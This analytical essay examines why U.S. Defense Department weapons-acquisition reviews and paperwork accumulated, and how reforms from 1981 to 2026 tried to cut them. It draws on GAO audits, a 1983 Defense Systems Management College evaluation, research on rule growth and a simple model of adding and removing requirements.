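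Besides producing the documents, nine programmes that had recently passed milestone B gave an average of 55 briefings each, over slightly more than a year and a half. Programme offices reported a similar number around 1980. Both groups of programmes are small and may have counted different things, so the similarity is only weak evidence that the number of briefings per gate had held steady.

### Eight levels and 56 offices

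A document could pass through eight levels of review above the programme office. According to Government Executive, it went first to the staff of the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related weapons, and then to the officer. Next came the service's functional staff, their senior managers and the service's acquisition executive. It then went to the functional staff and senior managers in the Secretary's office, and finally to the official who made the decision. Reviewers generally worked in sequence, so a new question at the sixth level could send the programme office back to a text that five levels had already accepted.

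As many as 56 offices could review an Air Force acquisition strategy (the overall plan for buying a weapon), some of them more than once. These strategies took over a year on average. An assessment of whether a weapon's technology was mature enough went through only four levels but still took seven months.

Programme officials told GAO that the functional staff usually wanted far more information than their own superiors did, much as the Army had found with Roland. For example, the Pentagon's head of systems engineering had issued guidance asking for short, specific engineering plans, but one Navy programme's plan grew from 100 pages to 243 as staff along the approval route asked for additions.

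Getting a requirement waived was also hard. The office in charge of an upgrade to the F-22 fighter asked for waivers from 17 requirements and got two. Some officials said it was often easier to write a document than to get permission to skip it.

GAO also asked how valuable the requirements were, and heard from the 24 programme managers, 25 programme executive officers, the three service acquisition executives and twelve offices on the Secretary's staff. On average they rated 24 of the 49 requirements as high value, 20 as moderate and five as less than moderate. (GAO also states that 24 requirements were "not highly valued", but the full breakdown gives 25.) The highly rated documents covered subjects such as strategy, technology, cost and testing. One of the five lowest was a plan for putting a unique number on each piece of equipment; an acquisition executive pointed out that contractors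 already numbered the parts.

The reviews scored much lower than the documents. Programme managers thought review added high value to only 10 per cent of the documents, moderate value to 61 per cent and less than moderate value to 29 per cent. The programme executive officers and acquisition executives gave similar answers. But one of the three acquisition executives and some senior officials on the Secretary's staff found staff reviews helpful because they made sure a document was complete before an executive read it.

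### Firms, the F-16 and classified programmes

GAO visited Boeing, Caterpillar, Cummins, Honda and Motorola Solutions to see whether a shorter procedure could work. All five approved new products in stages and wrote many of the same kinds of documents as the Pentagon. The main difference was that specialists on or close to the product team signed off most of the plans, and senior managers approved only the few that made the business case.

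Reviews at these firms went through one or two levels and usually took between a few weeks and a few months. Motorola Solutions sent its decision makers the material about a week ahead and dealt with their concerns one by one, so the meeting lasted about half an hour. At Cummins, specialist managers met senior programme managers every month. Decision makers who already know a project do not need dozens of briefings.

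It is less clear how much of this the Pentagon could copy. GAO picked firms with a record of success, so it did not see any where light review had ended badly. The firms' products are often simpler than weapons and take less than five years to develop, compared with ten to fifteen, so the same managers can often stay to the end. A firm also loses its own money when a product fails, and its managers have good reason to report trouble early. GAO acknowledges that the Pentagon has to use oversight to supply some of the discipline that firms get from the market. Two of the five firms had tried an inspection-heavy system after running into problems, but dropped it because it slowed the work and set inspectors against product teams.

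Weapons programmes make a closer comparison. GAO's main historical example is the F-16 fighter of the 1970s, which it describes as a programme with few levels of review, in which people discussed progress as it happened and wrote fewer formal reports. The F-16 may well have had an easier time than a programme in 2014, but the files that the Defense Systems Management College examined show that it still had to get through a lot of staff review. The F-16 office spent about six months preparing for its production review of October 1977. Its director held preliminary briefings on six subjects, including logistics, testing and production. The day after the Air Force's own council met, the Secretary's staff sent five more questions, and three others followed within days.

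Some classified programmes had a much shorter route. The manager reported to a programme executive officer, who reported directly to a board of the service's secretary, military chief and acquisition executive, along with the Pentagon's acquisition chief. The board decided by unanimous vote, though its senior civilians had separate authority to overrule. Officials said most of these programmes completed the milestone process in about two months.

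This shows that the Pentagon can approve a weapon with two levels above the programme office, but not that ordinary programmes could cut their reviews from two years to two months. Many of the laws on major programmes do not apply to highly classified ones, whose offices also have unusually experienced specialists, and the two figures may be measured from different starting points. GAO does not compare costs or delays between these programmes and others, so it is not known whether the shorter reviews missed more problems.

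### What managers' ratings cannot show

A programme manager can describe the burden of a review well, because he knows which staff he lost to it, how long he waited and which comments contradicted each other. He is much less well placed to judge the benefit, because a review is partly a check on him. GAO notes that managers and contractors have an incentive to be optimistic about what they can deliver. A reviewer who exposes an unrealistic schedule may help the Secretary a great deal while only making trouble for the manager.

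Reviews can also improve work before they begin. If an engineer tests a component properly because she expects a specialist to ask about it, the specialist will find nothing wrong and the manager will think the review wasted a month. The rating covers changes made during the review, but not work the office did earlier because it knew the review was coming.

A survey of managers can also miss the value of a review that rarely catches a mistake. Suppose a review prevents a $200 million mistake in one programme out of twenty and does nothing for the other nineteen. It saves an average of $10 million per programme, twice the estimated cost of writing all the documents. Yet nineteen managers in twenty would truthfully report that it had been useless to them, and a survey of 24 managers would have a 29 per cent chance of including none who had benefited.

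The choice of programmes makes this worse, because GAO surveyed only managers whose programmes had passed a milestone. A review saves the most when it stops a bad programme, but the manager of a stopped programme would not have been surveyed. GAO also says its samples are not meant to represent all major programmes.

These problems affect the ratings of reviews more than the ratings of documents. Offices on the Secretary's staff, which are among the documents' intended users, also rated the documents, so a plan with a low average score from writers and readers together is a good candidate for removal. The low scores for reviews come from acquisition executives further down the chain, although these executives also conduct reviews themselves.

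GAO also makes an argument that does not depend on ratings: oversight has intensified over the years while weapons have continued to run late and over budget, so the extra effort does not seem to have been worthwhile. That is a fair reason for doubt, but weapons also became more complicated over the same years, and the overruns might have been larger without the added reviews. Settling the matter would require comparing similar programmes with and without a particular review through to delivery, which neither GAO nor the College was able to do.

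## Why reviews accumulate: theories, experiments and testimony

Between 1969 and 1980, each Pentagon review came to cover more questions, involve more people and require more paperwork. The number of reviews rose for some programmes in the early 1970s and then fell. A good explanation of why review requirements accumulate has to fit both facts, so a cause that adds work to each review is more convincing than one that would be expected to keep adding new reviews.

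Scholars of bureaucracies and people who have worked in them suggest at least seven reasons why reviews accumulate. Nearly all sound plausible, so it helps to ask what evidence would count against each. The last column of the table gives the comments closest to each reason, and how many officials made them. The comments come from thirteen officials whom the Defense Systems Management College's evaluators interviewed for their 1983 study.

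| Proposed cause | What would count against it | Closest comment in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Departments add rules after failures | Rules grow as fast in years without failures | None |
| Officials take the blame for bad approvals but not for delay | Reviewers who answer for delay ask for just as much | The Secretary's staff felt they were the last chance before the decision (2) |
| Functional staff use the gate to enforce their own subject | Staff ask only for what the decision needs | Staff used the council as a "club" (3) |
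| The legislature demands detail | Programmes that Congress ignores face equally detailed reviews | Much of the council's detailed management came from Congress (2) |
| Staffs rehearse a briefing before each superior hears it | Programmes with fewer levels above them give as many briefings | The trouble lay with the staffs in between, not the council's members (2) |
| Overloaded seniors delegate to staff | Seniors stay away even when there are fewer reviews | Excess work passed down to staff (2) |
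| An addition needs one sponsor, a removal general consent | Officials remove requirements as readily as they add them | The chairman had limited power over the other members (2) |

All thirteen officials had held key roles in the process, and they spoke on condition of anonymity. The evaluators did not follow their questionnaire closely because each official had seen the council from a different post, so someone who said nothing about Congress may just have talked about other things. Some questions were also leading. The evaluators asked, for example, whether the members' staffs were using the process to enforce their functional roles, and three officials agreed that they were. The numbers are too small to rank the causes, but the officials did describe how the extra work arose.

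### Failures and blame

In the most familiar explanation, a programme goes wrong, an inquiry finds something that nobody checked, and the department then requires that check of every later programme. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman argued more broadly in *Red Tape* (1977) that most of the rules people resent began as protection for somebody, for instance against fraud, unfair treatment or careless spending. On this view, rules can become excessive because many groups each make a reasonable request, even if nobody is trying to expand their own power.

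Packard's own reforms fit this explanation, since he had the failures of concurrency in mind. The later additions fit it less well. Trouble in a programme often led to an extra review of that programme. In 1977, for example, the research director, worried about NAVSTAR's direction, called a review between milestones I and II. But this did not create a rule for other programmes, and some that broke their limits, such as the TACTAS sonar, got no extra review. The main permanent additions of the 1970s were milestone 0, which followed a White House circular, and the growing list of specialist advisers. None of the thirteen officials traced a standing requirement to a particular failure.

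Fear of blame can lead reviewers to add work even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose an extra study would cost a programme $1 million in delay and had a one in a thousand chance of catching a $200 million fault. It would save only $200,000 on average, so the department should not do it. But the reviewer does not pay for the delay, and missing the fault could damage his career, so he has reason to ask for the study anyway.

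Two officials said the Secretary's staff saw themselves as the last chance before the big decision, so they felt they had to understand whether the technical solution was adequate. Another thought the council sometimes did something "dumb" so that nobody could call it a rubber stamp. Two more complained that people could disrupt a programme "without leaving a track" and wanted a way to hold them accountable. This complaint is close to the blame theory because it describes reviewers who do not answer for the delay they cause.

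Fear of blame is more likely to have influenced career staff, who tended to stay longer, than senior political appointees. According to Fox, these appointees stayed in defence procurement for an average of only eighteen months, while major programmes took more than fifteen years, so an appointee who approved a bad weapon would usually have left before anyone found out. A proper test of whether fear of blame adds reviews would compare reviewers who answer for delay with reviewers who do not. The firms that GAO visited offer the closest comparison, since delay costs them money and they reviewed lightly, but they differed from the Pentagon in many other ways.

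### Functional staff and Congress

Suppose a logistics specialist has written a directive that programme managers ignore. For most of the year he can do little about it. But when a review approaches, a manager needs him to agree, or at least not to object, so the specialist can ask for an annex, a briefing or a new analysis.

Three officials other than those who called the council a club for obtaining compliance said that the staff should stop cramming everything into the review. They took this as a sign that the ordinary directives on each subject were not working. In 1975 the Acquisition Advisory Group had already concluded that each part of the Secretary's staff had almost autonomous power in its own field. It recommended barring the council's members and their staffs from using reviews to carry out their functional duties.

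In November 1979 the air-launched cruise missile programme office held a meeting to list the open issues and close as many as it could before its production review. Some of the Secretary's staff did not accept that an issue was closed once the office had done the work assigned to it. The office believed that each functional area was competing for space in the decision paper, and it expected "a lot of grief" if it refused to cooperate. Ten days before the council met, an official asked for a review of all the command, control and communications systems that supported the missile, to be finished before that meeting.

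Requests for information could also continue after a review. After the council considered production of the Navy's Harpoon missile in June 1975, several staffs asked for details they had not needed before. An internal Navy memo called this "micromanagement at its worst".

A less cynical explanation also fits many of these requests: the staff had lost touch with the programme. One staff member told the evaluators that they had no time to stay current between decision points. A main purpose of the October 1982 planning meeting for TACTAS was to tell the Secretary's staff how the programme was going. Regular progress reports should reduce the requests made at a review if ignorance is the main cause, but should make little difference if staff mainly want leverage. The evaluators recommended routine reports to senior officials, but their study could not show whether these would help.

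Both explanations fit the record of the 1970s, because both add questions and annexes to a gate without adding gates.

The evidence on Congress is more mixed. Two officials said the annual defence bills set many specific tasks, and that these tasks, or the threat of them, caused much of the council's detailed management. Three described a spiral in which Congress wanted more information faster, so the senior staffs asked more questions and grew larger. Two also thought the reviews let officials show Congress that they were doing something.

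Congress added studies and tests to some programmes. After the council's full-development review of the A-10 attack aircraft in January 1973, Congressman Mahon of the House Appropriations Committee asked the Pentagon to do further studies before awarding any contract. That July the Senate Armed Services Committee cut the number of preproduction aircraft from ten to six and demanded a fly-off against the older A-7D, although the Secretary of Defense had testified against such a test. The fly-off results supported what the Air Force had said earlier, and the changes slowed the programme and raised its development costs.

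But Congress also pushed programmes to go faster. In 1976 a Senate committee proposed another $8 million to speed up TACTAS, and the Pentagon brought its milestone II review forward by about six months. Congress set a production deadline of May 1981 for the Army's fighting vehicle. In 1975, under pressure from Congress and the Secretary's staff, the Army cut the plan for transferring and testing the Roland missile from $226 million over more than five years to $177 million over four and a half. After 21 months of turmoil, it returned to the longer schedule, with a budget of $265 million. In these cases legislators added tests, conditions and deadlines, which is only weak evidence that Congress multiplied the reviews themselves.

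### Rehearsals and absent seniors

Commanders disliked hearing a hard question for the first time in front of their superiors, so the staff at each level checked a briefing before it went higher. Two officials did not mind briefing the council's members but objected only to the "pushing and pulling" by the staffs in between. Another called micromanagement a symptom and said the cure was to remove layers of staff.

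A preparatory review could itself need a preparatory review. In November 1974 the Army added one about a month before its own council met, to make sure preparation was complete and to settle minor issues.

*Do Rules Breed Rules?* (2016) describes a similar pattern outside government departments. It uses archives and interviews to examine how external rules, including European and national ones, led to more internal rules at Gasunie, a Dutch gas company. Because it covers only one company, it can show how one rule leads to another but not how common this is.

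In a rough comparison of the three armed services, written rules explain little of the difference in review burden. The Army wrote long regulations and the Air Force a very short one, yet the Air Force's NAVSTAR office reported more meetings and briefings than any other in the College's examples. NAVSTAR was a joint programme, which added to its burden, but a service with few written rules of its own could still hold many rehearsals. The number of review levels probably matters more. The classified programmes that GAO described had few levels and quick reviews, although they were also free of many legal requirements.

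Overload could make this worse. If senior officials have too many programmes to review, they leave the work to their staffs. Staff members may not know what their superiors care about, so they ask about everything. The papers get longer, and the senior officials have even less time to read them. Two officials described work passing down in this way until people below the intended level were making the decisions. Three said that a busy council member could become a "conduit" for a staff member's opinion.

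The attendance records suggest that the number of reviews affected attendance but was not the main problem. The research director sent substitutes more often in mid-1975 and mid-1976, when many reviews came close together. But attendance was at its worst from 1979 to 1982, when the council met far less often.

Many of the same senior officials also sat on the Defense Resources Board, which the Secretary set up in 1979 to oversee the department's programme and budget decisions. They nearly always attended its meetings, and its chairman, the Deputy Secretary, had not missed one. Three interviewed officials gave a likely reason why attendance was better at the board than at the council. The Secretary's decision after a council review did not bind the budget, so staff who lost an argument at the review could reopen it when the department allocated money. Senior officials had little reason to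 prepare for a meeting whose result might not last. They may well have been overloaded, but fewer reviews would not necessarily have brought them back to the council.

### Why additions stay

The causes described so far explain why people add reviews. The total grows only if people also remove reviews more slowly than they add them.

Adding a topic to the decision paper is easier than removing one. Colleagues lose almost nothing by agreeing to an addition, because the programme office does the work. An official who wants to remove a topic has to persuade the specialist responsible for it and anyone else who might later be blamed for its absence.

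Nobody in the Pentagon was well placed to force reform. Two officials pointed out that the council's chairman was roughly the other members' equal day to day and had limited authority to settle issues. The Defense Systems Management College's evaluators found that no central manager controlled the staff's requests, or even knew how much work they created. An appointee who served for eighteen months also had little time to win everyone's consent. Fox adds that many of the features that frustrated reform were valuable to participants in industry, the services and Congress.

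Officials did sometimes cut parts of the review process. In 1980 they removed from the council the two members responsible for intelligence and for telecommunications and command systems. But two other officials replaced them, and the revised rules listed an adviser for communications, command, control and intelligence. The review therefore still covered those subjects, although their representatives had lost their votes.

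In *Safety clutter* (2018), the safety researcher Andrew Rae and his colleagues describe a similar problem in workplaces. They define clutter as safety activities that build up without making the actual work safer. Some duplicate each other, some apply a precaution to jobs that do not need it, and some specify a task in more detail than is useful. The researchers argue that organisations find it easier to add such activities than to remove them. Their examples make this mechanism convincing, but the researchers do not measure how quickly clutter grows.

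People may also fail to think of removing anything. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports eight experiments on this. In one, described in UVA Darden's *Add value through subtraction*, participants could stabilise a Lego platform by removing a single brick, but 59 per cent bought extra bricks instead. In two other tasks, described in Core77's *Why Less is More in Industrial Design is Hard*, 78 per cent of participants made a grid pattern symmetrical by adding squares to one side when they could have removed them from the other, and 80 per cent added text when asked to improve an essay they had written.

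Participants in the experiments found the better subtractive answer less often when the instructions did not hint at it, when they had only one chance to notice the drawbacks of adding, or when something else also demanded their attention. Meyvis and Yoon discuss the results in a commentary, *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (2021). They explain, in a passage that Slashdot reprinted, that participants recognised the value of subtractive answers but had failed to consider them. They also report that when an incoming university president asked for suggestions, only 11 per cent of the replies involved removing an existing rule, practice or programme. It is unclear whether that is too low, because nobody knows what share of the university's problems would have been best solved by removing something.

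Later experiments broadly support the finding but don't show that it holds equally everywhere. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive solution strategies in humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4o* cites one successful replication and another that found a weaker effect. *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* reports that the effect varies with those three factors. Meyvis and Yoon doubt that people will always prefer to add, because removing something does not require them to imagine anything new.

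The thirteen officials behaved a little like the participants. When asked for further ideas about the council, they offered two, a new review for closing down a programme and a fuller milestone II review that would take all day. Two officials supported each idea. The most common comment across all the interviews, with seven responses, was that the council lacked a long-range look at whether the services could afford their programmes. People who had complained about too much review therefore most often wanted another check. They may have been right about affordability, since Rice also thought that reviews neglected money. Some of their other comments called for cuts, such as fewer layers of staff.

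Still, overlooking subtraction probably explains only a small part of the growth in Pentagon reviews. The experimental tasks were short, and no participant's job depended on the result. Pentagon officials had decades to consider the problem and were repeatedly reminded of it. Fox counts more than 27 major studies of defence procurement between 1960 and 2009, most of which reached the same findings and made similar recommendations. If officials had mainly been forgetting to subtract, these reminders should have helped considerably. Fox concludes that the real obstacle was incentives, which senior managers found hard to identify and change, rather than a lack of ideas among reformers.

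### What long histories of rules show

The College's study covers fourteen years, which is a short period for judging whether growth continues. In *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou used Stanford University's archives to follow written rules over a much longer period. They treated the rules as a population in which rules are created, changed and abolished.

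Schulz (1998) had earlier used the same approach to ask whether bureaucratic rules lead to more rules. Using time series from a large American research university, he found that the university produced new rules more slowly as the number of existing rules grew. He argues that when staff already have a rule for a situation, they follow it, so they meet fewer situations that seem new, learn less and write fewer new rules.

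This is good evidence against the idea that rules must multiply faster and faster. It does not show that the number of rules will fall, because even if new rules are added more slowly, the total grows as long as more are added than abolished. A university's rules may also be a poor guide to weapons reviews, where a new technology can raise questions that no existing rule covers.

A count of new rules also misses growth inside existing ones. *Weber and legal rule evolution* examines every section of a regional water law over 90 years. Most of the law's expansion came from revising old sections rather than adding new ones. The Pentagon's milestones grew in much the same way, as the rules added one new milestone and many new topics at the old ones. The study links the expansion to court rulings, changes of political party and shocks such as war. Over the whole period, though, the law shrank.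 It went through long spells of gradual growth, each followed by a rapid collapse.

Changes of party may be an eighth cause, and the interviews support this. Three officials said that successive administrations had moved away from Packard's simple approach and that the strategy changed every two or three years. Another said that subjects such as the type of contract or ease of support went in and out of fashion. Each new team has a reason to revise the rules, and the list of subjects to review grows if the team adds its favourite without removing the last team's.

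A single cause probably doesn't explain all of this. *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations* (Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach, 2023) reviews research on the same problem across whole governments. The main drivers it discusses are public demands, political competition, fragmented institutions and processes inside the bureaucracy. Each has a fairly clear counterpart at the Pentagon.

### A simple model of accumulation

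A small calculation shows why removal matters as much as addition. Suppose that

reviews next year = reviews now × (1 − d) + a

where a is the number of reviews that officials add each year and d is the share of existing reviews that they remove. The numbers here are only illustrations. They are not fitted to data from the Pentagon or anywhere else.

Suppose there are three reviews at first, and officials add one every two years (a = 0.5) and remove 5 per cent of the existing ones each year (d = 0.05). On average, there are 3 × 0.95 + 0.5 = 3.35 reviews after one year and about 5.8 after ten. Growth slows because officials remove more reviews each year as the total rises. The total levels off at a ÷ d, or ten reviews, where removals equal additions.

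If officials remove 20 per cent a year and still add at the same rate, the ceiling is 2.5, and the number of reviews gradually falls from three towards it. At a removal rate of about 17 per cent, the number stays at three, because officials remove roughly the half a review that they add each year. Reviews can therefore multiply even if officials add very few, as long as they remove even fewer.

Schulz's finding lowers the number at which reviews level off. Suppose officials still add 0.5 reviews a year when there are three, but 0.05 fewer for each further review. If 5 per cent of reviews are removed each year, the total levels off at 6.5 rather than ten, which is still more than double the original three.

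In the model, if a reformer cuts ten reviews to three but leaves a and d unchanged, the number rises to about 5.8 after ten years.

The model is simplified. It treats all reviews as the same size and assumes steady removal, unlike the sudden collapses in the water law. For the Pentagon, it suits questions or documents better than gates, which grew much less. Estimating a and d would require a dated list of every requirement that officials added or dropped. The directives could supply part of that list, but not the questions that staff asked informally.

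### Useful growth and duplication

Some growth is useful, because engineers discover new hazards and a department that never added a question would miss them. Barry Bozeman, a scholar of public administration, uses the term "red tape" only for rules that impose a burden without serving their purpose. His *Bureaucracy and Red Tape* (2000) distinguishes between rules that were bad from the start and good rules that later went bad. A review can go bad even if its wording stays the same, for example when another office starts checking the same thing.

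Whether a new rule helps also depends on who will carry it out. Adding a question about a new hazard, for example, achieves little if no reviewer can judge the answer. *The more the better?* (Limberg, Steinebach and colleagues, 2021), a study of the growth of environmental rules across countries, argues that additional rules have an impact only where governments have the capacity to implement them. One of the thirteen officials had a similar doubt about the council. He found it hard to believe that the Secretary's office could have enough experts for all the technologies in the programmes it reviewed.

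Whether a weapon needs another review depends in practice on whether anything relevant has changed since the last one. Two officials complained that programmes had to prove their military usefulness again at every milestone. They thought repeating the proof was right when the threat or the technology had changed a lot, and a waste of time otherwise.

Both kinds of question came up in the 1979 production review of Copperhead, the Army's laser-guided artillery shell. The Army had recognised in 1973 that poor visibility would limit the shell, because a soldier has to keep a laser on the target and the shell has to detect the reflection. Six years later, reviewers challenged Copperhead because it was not an all-weather weapon. As far as the College's account shows, they had learned nothing new about the weather or the laser. The objection may have been sound, but reviewers should have raised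 it before the Army paid for development.

The reviewers also had new test results, which showed that the shell met its overall target for the chance of destroying a tank with one shot but was not reliable enough. The Secretary approved production but limited it to 200 rounds a month until the shell's reliability reached 0.8. The evaluators thought this constrained the programme unnecessarily, since the shell had met the overall target. One official they interviewed mentioned the decision only as an example of how the council could attach conditions and depart from a service's proposal. The limit still looks sensible, because it responded to new evidence and held back spending on a shell that needed more work.

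The limit also applied only until the shell was reliable enough, after which the Army could produce more. The topics that officials added to the Pentagon's instructions in 1977 and 1980 had no such end point, at least in the College's summary.

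## What happened when reviews were cut, 1981 to 2026

Congress and the Pentagon have tried many times since 1981 to remove review requirements, and each attempt is a rough test of whether a shorter process stays short. The table lists the main attempts, along with a 2009 law that mostly added requirements.

| Reform | What officials cut | What they added or let back in |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 to 1983 | Most production reviews by the Secretary; reviews of smaller programmes; pages | Annexes that did not count as pages |
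| Packard Commission, 1986 | Levels of command above the programme manager | Two more milestones; staff reviews of documents continued |
| Reform act of 2009 | Very little | Certifications before development |
| Laws of 2015 and 2016 | The Secretary's decision at many milestones | Independent risk assessments; goals for cost and fielding |
| Middle tier, from 2015 | Most of the ordinary rules, for efforts of up to five years | Regular data returns, cyber tests, advisory boards |
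| Overhaul of 2025 and 2026 | The joint requirements process, advisory boards, some approvals | Technology plans, software inventories, new justifications |

### Two reviews and a page limit

In 1981 Frank Carlucci, the new Deputy Secretary of Defense, began 32 procurement reforms. The Secretary would normally review a major weapon twice, once to approve the need and the concept, and again before full development. An armed service could decide on production itself if the programme had kept to its limits. Carlucci also doubled the spending threshold for a major programme, to $200 million for development or $1 billion for production. Page limits for the review papers followed.

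The number of reviews fell from 15 in 1980 to 11 in 1982, much less steeply than in the late 1970s. Three of the 1982 reviews still concerned production, including the one for the LAMPS helicopter. Programmes already under way may have stayed on the old route, so two years are too few to judge the change. But even if every programme had switched, programme offices would have saved less work than the rules suggest, because most briefings before a production review took place inside the service, which still had to make a decision.

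On 8 March 1983 Carlucci's successor, Paul Thayer, signed a revised instruction on preparing for reviews. The Defense Systems Management College was about to publish its evaluation of the council, and the evaluators added comments on the instruction. They thought the administrative burden had not fallen significantly. They approved of the page limit on the decision paper and its companion summary, but the limit did not cover annexes, and the instruction required so many, in so much detail, that they considered it a step back from earlier drafts.

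Specialist offices wanted annexes, as NAVSTAR's review had shown. Because the length limit did not cover annexes, it shortened the part that senior officials were most likely to read and left the functional staff free to ask for more annexes.

Thayer also made the planning meeting before a review optional, though it had been compulsory since 1977. The evaluators expected this to make preparation harder, because without a meeting where senior officials could settle early which issues mattered, each functional office could go on raising its own. The instruction also required the Secretary's staff to follow programmes between reviews. The evaluators favoured this but warned that it could turn into micromanagement. They were judging only the text of the instruction, because no programme had yet gone through a review under it.

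### The Packard Commission's short chain

David Packard returned in 1985 to chair a presidential commission on defence management, after a series of scandals over fraud and waste. The commission reported in 1986 that too many people stood between a programme manager and the officials who could make decisions. It proposed one Under Secretary to run procurement for the whole department, an acquisition executive in each service, and programme executive officers. Each programme manager would answer to one of these officers, who would answer to the service's acquisition executive.

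Congress and the Pentagon adopted most of this but did not reduce the number of gates. The Pentagon's 1987 directive had six milestones, numbered 0 to V. The last two came after a weapon had entered service, one to check its support in the field and the other to consider a major upgrade or a replacement.

In 2014, documents could still pass through eight levels of review despite the short chain of command. The commission had changed who gave the programme manager his orders, but the functional staffs at service headquarters and in the Secretary's office could still delay a programme they did not command by sending his documents back.

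### The certifications of 2009

Congress instead added reviews in the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009. GAO's *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2019) describes the main additions. Before development could start, a programme needed certification that officials had weighed cost, schedule and performance against each other, and independent verification that its technology was mature. In 2010 the Pentagon added cost targets and analyses of whether it could afford each programme.

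These were extra questions at an existing gate, as most of the additions in the 1970s had been. But the check on technology addressed a known problem. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) had found that almost three-quarters of the programmes started under what was then the Pentagon's latest policy began development with immature technology.

This episode is the strongest evidence in the record for adding requirements. GAO found that by 2016 the Pentagon was beginning to reduce cost growth across its major programmes. It is hard to credit the certifications alone, because officials were also making more realistic cost estimates and building more prototypes, and defence budgets were shrinking. Members of Congress still thought procurement was too bureaucratic and slow, and six years after adding the certifications, they began to loosen the process again.

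### Milestone authority goes back to the services

In defence acts passed in 2015 and 2016, Congress gave the services the final milestone decisions on many major programmes, which the Secretary's office had usually made until then. Three of the eight levels of review were in that office, so the change could have removed all three.

Moving the decision out of the Secretary of Defense's office would reduce reviews only if the Secretary's staff also gave up their own. In 2019 GAO reported that the Secretary's office and the services still disagreed about who should oversee what, and that senior leaders had not fully dealt with the dispute. A programme manager who is unsure which office can stop the programme has good reason to satisfy both.

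In the 2016 act, Congress also required major programmes to have goals for cost, fielding date and performance, and an independent assessment of their technical risks. Both requirements were slow to take effect. By March 2019 no programme had needed goals under the new process, and a working group was still deciding when the services could assess the risks themselves. Counting the requirements in the law would therefore have overstated the burden on programme offices at that point.

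The 2016 act also replaced the Under Secretary's post recommended by the Packard Commission with two posts, one for research and engineering and one for acquisition and sustainment. Thirty years earlier, reformers had wanted a single official in charge so that decisions would come faster.

### The middle tier

The 2015 act also created the middle tier of acquisition, a separate route for weapons that a service can prototype or field within two to five years. Programmes on this route are generally exempt from the ordinary rules on acquisition and requirements. By March 2019 the services were running 35 unclassified programmes this way, 24 of them in the Air Force. Some would cost billions of dollars.

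GAO found that the Pentagon had opened the route without deciding what information officials needed to choose these programmes or measure their progress. GAO recommended that it do so, and the Pentagon agreed.

The new route then gained requirements from its own rules and from rules that covered every route. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the middle-tier instruction requires regular data on each programme's quantity, schedule, technology and budget. A separate instruction from November 2020 requires repeated cybersecurity testing of programmes on every route. There were also advisory boards. By January 2026, Federal News Network's *Department of Defense acquisition reform* (2026) described the middle tier as "bogged down by bureaucracy".

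That is a commentator's judgement, unsupported by any count of reviews or documents. The boards may have existed from the start, and a service should be able to say what a multibillion-dollar programme is meant to deliver and when. Still, exempting the route from the ordinary rules evidently did not protect it from new ones. A specialist office that writes a rule for all programmes has little reason to exempt the fast ones, which are also exposed to cyber attacks.

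### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to simplify procurement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a broad overhaul that November, and Congress passed further changes in the fiscal 2026 defence act. According to *The Pentagon Built a Faster Engine, Nobody Built the Steering*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon has scrapped its joint requirements process, which examined what each new weapon had to do. The November strategy also moves middle-tier approvals to the "lowest permissible level" and replaces the advisory boards with a shared data system.

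Officials were still rewriting the rules in 2026. In July GAO described the 2020 general acquisition directive and the middle-tier instruction, last changed in November 2024, as the governing policies. The Pentagon expects to update part of its instruction for major programmes by the end of 2027. Most programmes therefore began the overhaul under rules that Pentagon leaders had criticised but not yet replaced.

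Some new requirements appeared alongside the cuts:

- The November 2025 strategy calls for technology maturation plans as a means of overseeing middle-tier programmes.
- In June 2026 the Pentagon reissued its policy on surviving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack. As Smith (2026), in *DOW Updates CBRN Survivability Requirements*, reports, the systems it covers must include the subject in their requirements, engineering plans and test strategies on every acquisition route.
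- In September the department's chief information officer issued an instruction to speed up military software. Vance (2026), in *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, describes the policy, which also adds inventories and risk assessments.
- An executive order of April 2026 requires officials to justify any contract that is not fixed-price.

The survivability policy replaced guidance from 2015, so some of its requirements were probably not new. No published count shows whether the additions outweigh the cuts. The additions show that functional offices are still writing rules for their own subjects while the department's leaders try to simplify the rules overall.

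Auditors can add requirements too. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) recommended that officials check whether future programmes planned to use the methods of leading firms, such as fielding a basic version first and improving it later. In July 2025 the Air Force added a slide on this to its template for acquisition strategy reviews, and the Space Force added a similar one to its briefing template. GAO then marked the recommendation to the Air Force as implemented. One slide takes little work and its questions are sensible, but a department that answers hundreds of recommendations this way can end up with a long briefing. GAO has no matching procedure for recording the removal of slides.

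Two of the recent changes are more promising because requirements no longer apply by default. The Army now has a library of requirements for releasing new equipment to soldiers, and programme offices choose the ones that fit. Under the older milestone process, they had to request a waiver for each requirement that did not fit, and waivers were hard to get.

The other change concerns the government's special accounting rules for contractors. MeriTalk's *DOD Moves to Shift Contractor Accounting to Commercial Standards* reports that a September 2026 memo seeks to make exemption from these rules normal. Until the responsible board agrees, officials will need senior approval for any acquisition strategy that would bring another business unit fully under the rules. This is a new approval, but it makes it harder to add oversight rather than to buy the weapon, and few earlier reformers made requirements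 harder to add.

The overhaul also replaces programme executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, who are supposed to have the authority to trade money and requirements between programmes. The Air Force began by giving the new title to five of its existing officers, according to Edwards's *Air Force Rolls Out Hegseth's Warfighting Acquisition System* (2026). In December 2026 GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* found that the services' plans did not fully match the practice of leading firms, partly because the services hesitated to give these executives full power. Packard's commission met the same difficulty in 1986, when a new post left other people with the right to object. *Durable Defense* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, predicts that the reforms will not last without sustained support and structural change.

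### Gates that did not bind

Shorter reviews are worthwhile only if they do not make the weapons worse. Programme outcomes have changed little, although the Pentagon revised its acquisition policy about eleven times between 1971 and 2005. GAO calculated that large development programmes begun in the 1970s overran their first estimates by 30 per cent, or $13 billion in 2005 dollars, and found similar results for the following decades. Richard Stewart, the Army's chief historian, concludes in his foreword to Fox's history that fifty years of reform brought only minor improvements.

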